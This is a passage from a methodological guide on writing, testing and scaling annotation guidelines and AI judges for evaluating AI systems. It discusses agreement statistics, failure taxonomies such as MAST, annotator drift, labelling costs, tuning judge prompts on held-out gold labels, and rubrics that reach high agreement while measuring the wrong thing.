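Three of the four held-out figures exceed the company's minimum of 0.67, but only the figure for type of source has an interval entirely above it. For the other three, the true agreement could be in the 0.50s or low 0.60s.

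The drop from 0.93 is weaker evidence of a fault than it first appears, because the two intervals overlap slightly and state-controlled outlets were so rare among the held-out sources that a few disagreements could lower alpha sharply. Raters probably agreed less on political lean because they have to infer it from the wording, whereas they can look up who publishes a source. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that having three categories makes agreement on lean harder to reach, but this explanation is unconvincing because alpha already corrects for chance and the type of source has six categories.

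Neutrality also requires interpretation, yet raters agreed fairly well. The standard has a flowchart that raters use to classify the user's request, for instance as a factual question or a request to argue one side, before applying the rules for that type. Each rule has examples that pass and fail, and a test in which the rater substitutes or removes words, such as swapping the names of two parties and asking whether the same phrasing would still seem fair. Such a test gives newcomers a procedure to follow, which may transfer better than a definition. No comparison group used the standard without these tests, so their effect is unknown.

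In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) had a new annotator apply a much larger set of categories. They classified 1,593 reports of failures in AI agents, taken from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss faults. For each report, annotators recorded whether the agent or something outside it was responsible, the stage of work, the ability involved and one of 65 types of failure. For example, the agent is responsible for a failed call to an online service if it invented an argument, but not if the service was down.

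Early pilots reached a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers then refined the rules and froze them. After that, a second annotator with 14 years of experience in computer science labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa with the original labels ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for GitHub and from 0.61 to 0.79 for the papers. For the type of failure, it was 0.65 for GitHub and 0.72 for the papers, which is respectable with 65 options.

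This annotator had first calibrated on a separate set of records. That kept the test items unseen, but any explanations given during calibration would not be available to a later reader of the codebook. With only one newcomer, we also can't tell whether a misreading of the rules is one that others would share or a result of that person's habits. Adding a second newcomer who is given only the published codebook would address both problems.

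The new assistants who tested Cheng and colleagues' revised guidelines agreed less than the original assistants did. A team should therefore expect some drop in agreement when new annotators take over, and should decide in advance how large a drop it can accept on each dimension.

### Changing the material

New annotators and new material test different things, so it helps to change one at a time. If the original annotators start to disagree when they label outputs from a new model, the guideline probably lacks rules for those outputs. If only the new annotators disagree, the guideline leaves out something annotators need to know.

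A new model can produce outputs that nobody considered when writing the guideline. An accuracy rule for financial advice may work well while systems only write text, but it does not cover how to score a system that gives correct advice and then transfers the wrong amount. New tasks can cause similar problems. A rule against one-sided answers makes sense for a factual question, but would penalise a system for writing a persuasive speech that a user asked for. Forum AI's neutrality standard avoids this by counting a refusal to argue the requested side as a failure.

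Translation alone does not make a guideline suitable for another country. The Japanese health benchmark, for example, contained the Brazilian emergency number. Forum AI labels political lean as left or right in the American sense, and plans to add other labels. Gong and colleagues write that moving their benchmark to another market would require changes, including new compliance rules. Goldfarb and colleagues expect to rebuild the expert network and the standards for a new field such as healthcare or defence, and to keep only the method of developing and testing them.

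Material also changes over time. Forum AI aims to keep 65% of its test prompts fixed and to refresh the rest as the news changes. Annotators can label fixed and new prompts mixed together in one session. If they agree less on the new prompts than on the fixed ones, the guideline is probably becoming out of date, but if agreement has fallen on both, the cause is more likely to be the annotators.

### MAST on systems that did not shape it

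Other researchers have taken up MAST, the best-known list of failures in multi-agent systems, where several AI agents work together. Cemri and others published it in 2025. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), expert annotators analysed 150 traces, which are records of what the agents did and wrote, and reached a kappa of 0.88. The list has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The published dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks.

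The 0.88 comes from experts who worked on the list. Later papers show how well the list works for people who did not. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to classify three new cases in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. In the first, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, which the paper classed as a breakdown in communication. In the second, later agents passed on a confident estimate without checking the evidence behind it, a clear failure of verification. In the third, the agents sought consensus and settled near the midpoint of their estimates. The paper found no single category that fitted this case cleanly and chose the closest, number 2.4.

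The paper describes category 2.4 as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target. But *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used MAST to classify failures of its own agents, defines it as an agent failing to share relevant information. The two papers may be based on different versions of the list, or one may be based on a misreading of it. In either case, a reader who combined their counts for this category would be adding up different kinds of failure. Anyone who reuses a guideline should therefore include the definitions they applied and the version they used.

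MAST was still useful on another system. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had an agent called SWE-agent try to repair 50 software faults. It repaired 50% when it received no prompt to review its work, 60% when it wrote free-form reflections, and 68% when it checked its work against MAST. With a list of failures drawn from the agent's own traces, it repaired 70%, one more fault than with MAST. The experiment measures whether the categories help an agent find mistakes, not whether two people would label those mistakes the same way. But it suggests that a general list can keep much of its practical value on a system it was not designed for.

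### Items that fit no category

Annotators can agree with each other even when the guideline has a gap, because those who have to choose a category will often choose the same nearest one. A test on new material therefore needs a "no category fits" option, with a space to describe the problem. The share of items marked this way is one measure of how well the guideline covers the new material.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen tested their categories on new material by freezing them and then searching for papers published after their original search. Twelve new papers contained 69 failures, and 68 of them fitted an existing type. The exception was "context collapse", which may need a type of its own. The 95% Wilson interval for the true share of failures that fit no existing type runs from below 1% to about 8%. The real uncertainty is greater because failures from the same paper tend to resemble each other.

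Catch-all categories also make high coverage easier to achieve. This list has a general code for each kind of responsibility, for use when the evidence does not support a more specific one, and one of these general codes accounts for 6.4% of the GitHub failures. A list of only "the agent's fault", "something else's fault" and "both" would cover nearly every failure without explaining much about them. Teams should count catch-all labels separately from specific ones.

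The same researchers inspected 50 randomly chosen GitHub failures from their collection and judged that 39 did not fit any category in MAST. Many of the failures in their collection involve online services, computing environments or a single agent, which MAST was not meant to cover because it is about cooperation between agents. MAST also makes finer distinctions than their list does about how agents coordinate. The result therefore describes a difference in scope, and it comes from researchers who created an alternative to MAST.

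People can be inconsistent in judging whether an item fits. Besides inspecting the 50 failures directly, Li, Bahsoon and Chen had matched each of their 65 types to MAST's categories. That matching implied that 33 of the 50 failures did not fit. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, which gives a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.32. Two people should therefore judge coverage separately, as they would any other dimension.

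### New categories for each system

Cemri and colleagues question whether one list of failures can fit every system. A general list cannot include failures specific to roles or tasks that its writers never saw, such as when a mathematics agent reaches a tidy answer by violating a physical law. Their method, AdaMAST, uses language models to write a new list of failures from each system's traces.

The lists for six domains had little in common. The average Jaccard overlap (the number of shared categories divided by the number that appear in either list) was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 categories would have if they shared five. The overlap rose to 0.50 when the comparison covered only broad families of failure, such as endless repetition or the wrong output format. Some of the difference could come from a language model giving the same failure two names. A good comparison would be the overlap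 between two lists written separately for the same domain.

Four AI annotators test each new list of categories before use by labeling five held-out traces. The list passes if their agreement (average pairwise kappa) is at least 0.75 for broad areas of failure and coverage is at least 0.70. If it fails, the method merges, adds or redefines categories and repeats the test on five more traces, for up to five rounds.

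Testing on held-out traces with a minimum set in advance is good practice, but this test is easier to pass than the one Krippendorff describes. The annotators find errors independently, but then reconcile their findings and deliberate about categories. They also share a set of decision rules and examples that grows each round. Their agreement is partly due to the discussion and the shared rules, so a later user would need both to reproduce it. Because the kappa is for broad areas, annotators could also pass while often disagreeing about the specific category.

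Repeating the test until the list passes adds another bias. If a mediocre list had a 20% chance of passing any one round by luck, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. A team can correct for this by testing the passing list once more, unchanged, and reporting only that result.

Cemri and colleagues state that the test shows only that annotators can apply a list consistently, not that its categories are correct. For an outside check, they used 117 traces that four software engineers had already labelled with a different, hand-written list. A panel of AI annotators, given the same prompts each time, scored 0.516 for agreement with the engineers on broad areas when using the hand-written list and 0.682 when using the new list. The method had produced the new list without using the engineers' labels. This result is stronger evidence than the annotators' agreement with each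 other, but it covers only broad areas, and no human newcomers applied the new list.

### Rules that nobody uses

A guideline can also contain rules that never apply to the new material. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that the MAST category for repeating a step accounted for 15.7% of its agents' failures and the one for withholding information accounted for 0.8%. A category about sharing information between agents will be rare if one agent does most of the work. Keeping such a category takes up annotators' time and gives them another option to choose by mistake, but removing it would make comparison with other studies harder.

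You need many items to show that a rule is unused. If a rule applies to none of 100 items, it could still apply to up to about 3% of the material. When Cemri and colleagues applied a 30-category list to 223 traces, every category occurred at least once. But in several of their other lists, the most common fifth of the categories accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of all occurrences. Rules also go out of use. In one system, 12 of the 28 failure categories had stopped appearing by the 92nd round of changes made to improve it.

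A category that applies to everything needs attention too. In the same project, a category for breaking formatting instructions applied to every trace in one analysis. The fault was worth fixing, but the category could not help anyone tell better runs from worse ones.

A rule may also go unused because newcomers failed to recognise the situations it covers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that its categories come from particular datasets, models and ways of organising agents, and calls for validation in more open-ended settings. In such a setting, a count of zero may mean that the failure did not happen or that nobody noticed it. To find out which, the coordinator can add a few items to which the rule certainly applies, without marking them. If both newcomers cite the rule on those items, it is clear but rarely needed. If they miss it, the team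 should rewrite the rule or add an anchor example before concluding that the new material has no such failures.

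## How is the finished guideline applied at scale, by people or by an AI judge?

During a pilot, the team reads every disagreement. When it uses the finished guideline to label thousands of items, most items get a single label that nobody checks, so the team has to catch mistakes by reviewing a small sample. It also has to decide how much of the labeling to give to an AI judge, which can apply the same guideline for far less money but has to be tested separately.

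### Choosing and checking annotators

Before starting, each annotator labels a set of gold items they have not seen, and the team admits annotators who match the gold labels often enough. A short test lets many weak annotators through. If the pass mark is 80%, someone who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a test of 10 items, but only a 16% chance with 30 items. The longer test also raises the chance of passing for someone who is right 90% of the time, from 93% to 97%. Rare labels need a separate minimum, because if 5% of the gold items are dangerous answers, an annotator who marks every answer safe will still match 95% of the labels.

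In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) created a test for language models by having 13 physicians read lung cancer patients' notes and trace each patient's path through the American treatment guidelines. The researchers recruited the physicians through data vendors, screened them for knowledge of oncology and checked their certification in official registries. They also banned the use of AI and enforced the ban with time-tracking software and periodic screenshots. An annotator who copies a model's answer makes that model look more accurate than it is, so such a ban matters whenever a team will use the labels to test an AI system.

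Annotators who pass the test can become careless later. To catch this, the coordinator mixes gold items into ordinary work without marking them. These are called *hidden control items*. If 5% of the items are controls, an annotator who labels 200 items a week meets 10 of them. If that annotator's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, they make only one or two extra mistakes on the controls in the first week, which could easily be bad luck. After four weeks they have made about six extra mistakes on 40 controls, which is unlikely to be chance. The coordinator has to replace the controls from time to time because annotators may start to recognise them.

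A second annotator should also label a random share of the ordinary items blind throughout the project. This can reveal problems with kinds of output that appeared after the team chose the controls. But if both annotators pick up the same wrong habit, they will keep agreeing, and only the controls will reveal the change.

Some annotators need more checking than others. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicians built a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. In the largest of three groups, 100 physicians wrote cases and 19 senior colleagues checked 10% to 30% of each physician's work, depending on the quality they had seen so far. The same approach would suit labelling, but the team would have to calculate its published agreement figure from a fixed random share of the labels, because extra checks on the weakest annotators would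 pull the figure down.

### Detecting drift

Annotators' standards can change gradually without anyone deciding to change them. The researchers who rated the same research idea twice, about three weeks apart, often gave it a different score the second time. Comparing the controls with the double-labelled items helps to find the cause:

| What the team sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
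| One annotator matches fewer controls | That person is tired or has changed their standard | Retrain them and recheck their recent labels |
| Everyone matches fewer controls | The group has adopted a new interpretation, or the gold labels are out of date | Ask a domain expert to review the controls |
| Agreement on ordinary items falls, but everyone still matches the controls | The outputs have changed | Look for missing rules |

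The coordinator can also slip items from the first week into the eighth week's work and compare each person's old and new labels. This works even for items without a gold label.

Drift does the most damage when the outputs being compared are scored at different times. If annotators score all of Model X's answers in March and all of Model Y's in May, and become stricter in between, Model Y will look worse than it is. Mixing both models' answers in every batch spreads the drift evenly between them.

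### When a rule changes

Every label should include the version number of the guideline the annotator used. Suppose a team has scored 2,000 financial answers with the accuracy rule from the earlier example, which accepts an approximate figure within 10% of the true value. An expert then decides that the limit should be 5%. This change can only affect answers that contain an approximate figure and scored above 0. If there are 400 of these, the team can relabel them and keep the other 1,600 labels.

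The team can also relabel a random 100 of the 1,600 answers to check that it has picked out the right ones. If none of those labels changes, probably fewer than 3% of the 1,600 would change. The annotators should not see the old labels while relabelling, and the team should keep both the old and new labels. Until the relabelling is complete, the team should not compare models scored under different versions of the guideline.

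A team using an AI judge has to record version numbers for the guideline, the prompt and the underlying model, because a provider may replace a model while keeping its name. Whenever one of the three changes, the team has to test the judge on gold labels again. Relabelling everything with a judge is usually cheap, so the team has less need to work out which items a new rule affects.

### What expert labels cost

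The cancer study shows why teams want AI judges. The notes averaged about 55,000 characters, and a physician took an average of 46.5 minutes to label one. At $500 an hour, each note costs $387.50 to label, and 121 notes take about 94 hours and cost about $46,900.

Unell and colleagues had 11 of the notes labelled twice, and four of those needed adjudication. The table assumes that the same share of any double-labelled notes would need a third physician, who would take as long as the first two:

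| Plan | First labels | Second labels | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels only | $46,900 | – | – | $46,900 |
| Second labels for 10% (12 notes) | $46,900 | $4,650 | $1,550 | $53,100 |
| Second labels for all 121 notes | $46,900 | $46,900 | $17,050 | $110,850 |

The actual cost was probably higher than the figure in the first row. The researchers put the total at more than 130 hours, which would cost over $65,000 at the same rate. The second labels account for about nine of the extra 36 hours, and meetings and training may account for much of the rest.

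Double-labelling 10% of the notes is cheap here but provides very little information. The physicians chose the same final treatment for seven of the 11 notes, so the 95% interval for their true agreement runs from about 35% to 85%. Second labels for 50 notes would cost about $19,400 before adjudication and narrow the interval to roughly 50–76%. As with the test on newcomers, the precision of the estimate depends more on the number of items than on their share of the total.

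One of the four disputes arose because a physician had recorded the wrong stage of cancer. The other 110 notes had only one label, so nobody would have noticed a similar error in them. A language model tested against these labels would lose a point for giving the right treatment whenever the physician was wrong.

Reviewing a label takes less time than labeling again from scratch. In the Chinese benchmark, a physician needed 8 to 16 hours to write a case and its criteria, and an independent reviewer needed 2 to 4. Judging by the breast-screening figures, however, a reviewer who sees the first answer may be too ready to accept it. Review is a reasonable way to catch slips, but measuring agreement requires a second label from someone who hasn't seen the first.

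### Turning the guideline into a prompt

An AI judge's prompt contains the same material a human annotator would be given: the item, the definition of the dimension, the scale, the rules and the anchor examples. It also specifies the reply format, usually a short reason and a label that a program can read.

The team has to decide how many criteria to give the judge at once. Zheng and colleagues give their judge the medical case, the AI system's answer and a single criterion, and it returns true or false with an explanation. An answer with 30 criteria therefore needs 30 judgements. If the judge's reply is unreadable, the criterion counts as not met.

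In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead put all the criteria for a financial report, often more than a hundred, into one prompt. That saves money, but a judge might overlook some criteria in such a long list. To check, they ran the same prompts three times on a sample of reports. The verdict was the same all three times for 91% of the criteria. It varied slightly more for criteria about insight than for criteria about following instructions. The judge was therefore fairly stable, although it could have repeated the same mistake three times.

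Some steps should be done by ordinary code instead of the model. Goldfarb and colleagues use a language model only for steps that need judgement, and use code to add up scores and apply deductions. In the investment guideline, for example, a model could decide whether an advisor guaranteed a return. If so, a program could set the other two scores to 0, and it would apply that rule every time.

Some models use a long guideline better than others. When Kim and colleagues put human guidelines into prompts for marking names in medical abstracts, models with more reasoning did better on all three collections tested. With reasoning, DeepSeek's F1 on disease names rose from 0.29 to 0.55, and GPT-5's from 0.69 to 0.73.

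### Why the gold labels have to be split

A first prompt rarely works well, so the team compares the judge's labels with gold labels, reads the differences and rewrites the prompt. After enough attempts, some versions will score well partly by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 gold items, and each prompt would match 80% of labels in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would match about 87% on average, purely by chance. In practice, the prompts would share many errors, so the best score would still be inflated, but by less.

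The team divides the gold labels at the start, using one part to adjust the judge and the other to test it once, when the prompt is final. If the team rewrites the prompt after reading the test errors, it needs new test items, because the old ones were used to adjust the judge.

Goldfarb and colleagues made such a split for Forum AI's judges and kept the written standards fixed while they adjusted each judge. If they had let the standards change too, they could have raised agreement by redefining the labels to suit the judge.

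On the held-out items, the judge's average F1, with common categories given more weight, was 0.81 for the type of source, 0.97 for state control, 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political lean. When every category counts equally, the figures are 0.75, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.73, so the judge was weaker on some of the rarer types of source. The unweighted figure is important for state control because, if only 5% of outlets were state-controlled, a judge that never flagged one would still have a weighted F1 of about 0.93. Its unweighted F1 would be only 0.49, so 0.95 shows that Forum AI's judge did recognise such outlets.

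It is harder to tell how close the judge came to the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 for the experts' agreement with each other and an F1 of 0.81 for the judge's agreement with the experts. These scores are not directly comparable, because F1 is not corrected for chance the way alpha is.

Gong and colleagues use quadratic weighted kappa for both comparisons. Their judges are based on GPT-4o:

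| Dimension | Two people | Judge and final human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's logic | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Investor's realism | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Advisor's compliance | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Advisor's accuracy | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Advisor's personalisation | 0.93 | 0.75 |

An appendix on the advisor judge describes its three figures as a comparison with held-out human labels, but it does not cover the two investor dimensions. If the researchers refined the investor judge's prompt on the same conversations they used to test it, the 0.89 for logic is too high. Forum AI gives readers more information on this point because it states how many items it used for adjustment and how many for testing.

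The drop in agreement on compliance deserves the most attention. People hardly ever disagreed with each other about whether an advisor had broken a rule, but the judge disagreed with them noticeably more often. All the systems in the study passed the compliance gate, and catching a single violation that the judge missed could have made one fail.

### Comparing a judge with the human level

An AI judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with one another. Three studies measured both. Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians apply the same criteria to answers from 11 AI systems, and each group made 82,500 decisions. Luan and colleagues compared three language models with three financial analysts on 4,052 decisions about reports. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI systems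 respond when a user disputes their answer. An AI judge and two people labelled whether the system maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim.

| Task | Measure | Judge with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for medical answers | Macro-F1 | 0.759 (GPT-5.1), 0.826 (trained judge) | 0.772 |
| Criteria for financial reports | Cohen's kappa | 0.694 | 0.622 |
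| What happened to a disputed claim | Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The trained judge in the first row is Qwen3-8B, a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on physicians' decisions about answers from 12 other AI systems. Without that training, it scored 0.777. The 12 systems and the 11 in the test had apparently answered the same 250 cases, so the judge had probably learned from physicians' decisions on many of the same criteria. Its score of 0.826 measures how well it judges answers from new AI systems, but it might do worse on new medical cases.

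Agreement between people is a useful reference point for an AI judge, but it isn't an upper limit, because a judge that is only slightly more accurate than people can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. If two people are each right on 90% of yes/no items and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 82%. A judge that is right on 95%, and whose mistakes are also independent, will agree with each of them on 86%.

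### Equal agreement, different errors

A judge can match the human level of agreement and still make different mistakes from people. GPT-5.1's agreement with the physicians was nearly as high as their agreement with each other, but it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The physicians' disagreements with each other went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the average. GPT-5.1's disagreements with them leaned towards "not met", so it would give an AI system a score about 14 to 17 percentage points lower than the physicians would.

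Zheng and colleagues regard this strictness as a conservative choice. It affects rankings less than scores, since GPT-5.1 and the trained judge put the same system first and shared four of their top five. But strictness matters when a score has a fixed threshold. In this benchmark, an answer earns credit only if it meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria. The researchers based that minimum on physicians' answers graded by other physicians, but they graded the AI systems with GPT-5.1, which is stricter than the physician graders.

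The financial study shows a different pattern. When all three analysts agreed and all three models agreed, the two groups chose the same label on 98.7% of decisions. These were the easier decisions, about 71% of the total. On the rest, the majority of analysts and the majority of models disagreed about 30% of the time, a figure calculated from the published totals. The models were unanimous on 569 of the 940 decisions that split the analysts. Three AI judges can therefore agree on an answer that experts would not find clear, possibly because the models share habits that a panel of people would not.

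In the study of disputed claims, the judge matched the people on only 44.9% of the responses that both people had labelled the same way, although kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 suggest that the judge and the people were equally uncertain. The match rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim. So the judge mostly recognised whether a system had backed down, but apparently made finer distinctions differently from the people.

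The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% agreement with the first person on the full set of 320 responses. The two people agreed on 69 of 100 responses, so the judge matched them on 31 of those. Even if it had also matched the first person on all 31 responses where the two people disagreed, it would have agreed with that person on only 62 of the 100. The 100 may have been an unusual sample, or one of the figures may be wrong.

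A team can look for such differences by counting the judge's errors in each direction, separately for each AI system and each kind of item. It should also read the cases where people were unanimous and the judge disagreed. For example, a judge may reward length or a confident tone. Adding more items will not help with this, because the judge will repeat the error on each one.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

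A team can correct the overall failure rate for its judge's errors by using two figures from the held-out gold labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly failing answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of truly acceptable answers that it passes.

Suppose the judge flags 30% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.90. The flagged answers include 86% of the real failures and 10% of the acceptable answers:

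share flagged = sensitivity × true failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true failure rate)

Solving for the true failure rate gives:

true failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected failure rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.76, or about 26%. In 1,000 answers, that is about 263 failures. The judge would catch 226 of them and also flag 74 of the 737 acceptable answers, for a total of 300 flagged. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

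The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on how well the team has estimated the judge's two error rates. If the team estimates them from 100 failing and 100 acceptable gold answers, and the judge scores 1,000 new answers, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 34%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Having the judge score 10,000 new answers would barely narrow the interval, but adding acceptable answers to the gold set would narrow it considerably.

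Those error rates can also differ between the models under comparison. Suppose the judge flags 30% of Model Y's answers too, but Y writes at length and the judge wrongly flags 15% of its acceptable answers instead of 10%. Y's true failure rate is then about 21%. The two models would look identical if the team made no correction or used the same specificity for both. A team comparing models therefore needs gold labels for each of them.

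The correction is of little use for rare failures. If 1% of answers are dangerous, this judge would flag nearly 11% of all answers, and about 92% of its flags would be false alarms. If it flagged only 8%, the formula would give a negative failure rate, which means the specificity estimate is too imprecise for the task. It is better to have people check the flagged answers, along with a random sample of the others to find failures the judge missed. The same check is necessary whenever individual labels matter, because the correction changes only the overall rate and doesn't show which flags are wrong.

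### Revising a human guideline for an AI annotator

Models often need written instructions that human annotators did not. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the training sessions in which new annotators label some examples, hear what they got wrong and remember it. A model has had no such session, so the team has to write down what annotators learn there.

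In their example, annotators had marked the names of diseases in a collection of medical abstracts. GPT-4o often failed to mark "tumor", perhaps because the word can refer to a lump rather than a disease. The annotators had followed a medical dictionary that lists it as a disease, but the model did not have that dictionary. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues argue that when annotators need training, the written guideline is incomplete. If so, adding a rule about "tumor" would help new human annotators as well as the model.

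Kim and colleagues later had language models revise the guidelines themselves, in a loop:

1. The model labels 10 documents using the current guideline.
2. A program compares its labels with the gold labels and finds the most common kind of error.
3. The model compares those errors with similar cases it got right, and proposes an explanation.
4. It turns the explanation into a general rule with an exception, and inserts the rule into the guideline.
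5. It labels the 10 documents again. If the result is no better, the loop ends and the last change is discarded.

In one run, GPT-5 missed seven mentions of general conditions, many of them in lists of symptoms. After it added a rule for such lists, it missed only one, but the revision also produced some new false positives.

Kim and colleagues tested the revised guidelines on 100 other documents from each of three collections. On disease names, GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.73 with the original guideline to 0.76 with the revised one. Across all the models and collections, revision typically added 0.01 to 0.03, and for DeepSeek the gains were too small to rule out chance. Ten documents are probably too few to show most of the errors a model will make, but two rounds of the process with GPT-5 on one collection cost only about $4 and took 28 minutes.

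A person may still revise the guideline better than a model does. In the 2025 experiment by Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, overall F1 was 0.36 with a short prompt, 0.46 with the human guideline, 0.50 after a model revised it and 0.58 when a human expert revised it using the model's report. But F1 fell for phrases that name several diseases at once, such as "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes", from 0.42 with the original guideline to 0.24 after the model's revision and 0.07 after the expert's. A team should therefore check every category after each revision, and keep a set of items that the judge previously labelled correctly to test whether a new rule makes it mislabel any of them.

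### Can one text serve both?

A good reason to give human annotators and an AI judge the same rules is that they may otherwise disagree only because their instructions differ, for example when the judge's prompt contains a rule the annotators never saw. Alnasser and colleagues avoided this by prompting their judge with the codebook their human annotator used.

People and AI judges do not need the same document, though. As Cheng and colleagues point out, people need concise instructions, while models do best with detailed ones. People also have no use for instructions about output format. A practical arrangement is to keep one master text with every definition, scale and rule, and to produce two versions from it. People get a short version with a searchable appendix, and the judge gets the full text plus its formatting instructions.

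Anyone who adds a rule for the judge has to decide whether it changes which label is correct. A reminder to read the whole answer can stay in the prompt because it doesn't change the correct label. A rule that "tumor" counts as a disease can change it, so that rule belongs in the master text, with a new version number and a check of the human labels it affects. To test whether the two versions still contain the same rules, the team can give some annotators the short version and others the judge's version, and have both groups label the same new items. If the labels differ more between the groups than within them, the rules no longer match.

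## Does high agreement show that the guideline measures the right thing?

Suppose a guideline tells annotators to judge whether an answer is well supported by counting its citations. Three or more is a pass, and fewer is a fail. Two annotators label 100 answers and differ on only one, so their kappa is about 0.98. An expert then checks which of the answers are true, with these invented results:

| | Three or more citations | Fewer than three | Total |
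|---|---|---|---|
| **True answers** | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| **False answers** | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The pass rate is 55% for both true and false answers. The kappa between passing and being true is therefore 0, so the score does not measure truth. New annotators would apply the rule just as consistently, because it only requires counting to three.

Counting citations also meets the four standards for rubric criteria that Chen and colleagues list in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*: criteria should be explicit, organised, separable and open to independent, reproducible checking. Software that measures a text is even more consistent than people, because it gets the same result every time. But *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that standard automatic measures failed to capture annotators' preferences about relevance, coherence and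 fluency.

### How pilots can lead to the wrong measure

Repeated pilots could lead a team to measure truth by counting citations, even though few teams would choose that measure at the start. In the first draft, annotators might judge whether the sources support the answer's claims. They disagree about how much support is enough, and kappa is 0.50. The team changes the rule to require a source on the same subject as each claim, and kappa rises to 0.75. Some annotators still disagree about what counts as the same subject, so the team requires three citations instead, and kappa reaches 0.98.

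Each revision solves a real problem and raises agreement, but the score no longer depends on whether the sources support anything, and none of the pilot figures show this. Deleting every dimension with low agreement creates a similar problem, because the qualities that are hardest to agree on may matter most.

To check that the guideline measures the right thing, experts can choose about 20 answers before the first pilot and decide what each should score. The set should include false answers with many citations and true answers with none. If annotators using a revised rule give these answers the wrong scores, the team should reject the rule, however much it improves agreement.

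### Spelling and creativity in Korean essays

A study of Korean essays shows how much the choice of criteria can matter. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) re-examined scores that three university students of Korean language and literature had given to 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models, including GPT-4o. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points.

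| Criterion | Contribution to the AI essays' lead |
|---|---|
| Spelling and related conventions | +4.72 |
| Register (suitably formal language) | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| The other ten criteria together | +12.68 |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the gap. All 72 ratings of AI essays were at the maximum for spelling, and 70 were at the maximum for register. The student essays had the highest average scores for creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with one model for creative expression.

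The readers agreed poorly on those last three criteria. For the average of three readers, agreement was 0.82 on the total score but between 0.23 and 0.41 on creativity and natural phrasing. Deleting the three criteria for low agreement would have increased the AI essays' lead from 18.35 points to 23.34, even though the maximum score would have been lower.

The sample has only two student essays for each of three school levels. The readers also helped to write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from AI, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it, so their beliefs about AI writing could have influenced both the criteria and the scores. The results also don't show that the students were more creative, because the readers ranked the sources differently on those criteria.

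Half of the total's points are for expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the official Korean framework that the readers adapted. A team interested mainly in correct, formal prose might want that emphasis, but the total would be poor evidence about who writes better essays overall.

### An AI judge that preferred imitations

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), a paper from researchers at Meta, reports a similar problem with AI judges. The researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from published papers and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then compared the replacement with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

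When asked only which section was better, the judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 write a rubric for each missing section. With these rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

The rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model could score well by squeezing a summary of the whole paper into its introduction, while the original author lost points for leaving details to later sections. Each item could be accurate and easy to verify even though the list as a whole rewarded bad writing.

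Li and colleagues then repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics so that the experts' sections would score higher. On five papers not used in the revisions, the average score of the experts' sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics favoured sections that stuck to their purpose and included only carefully selected details.

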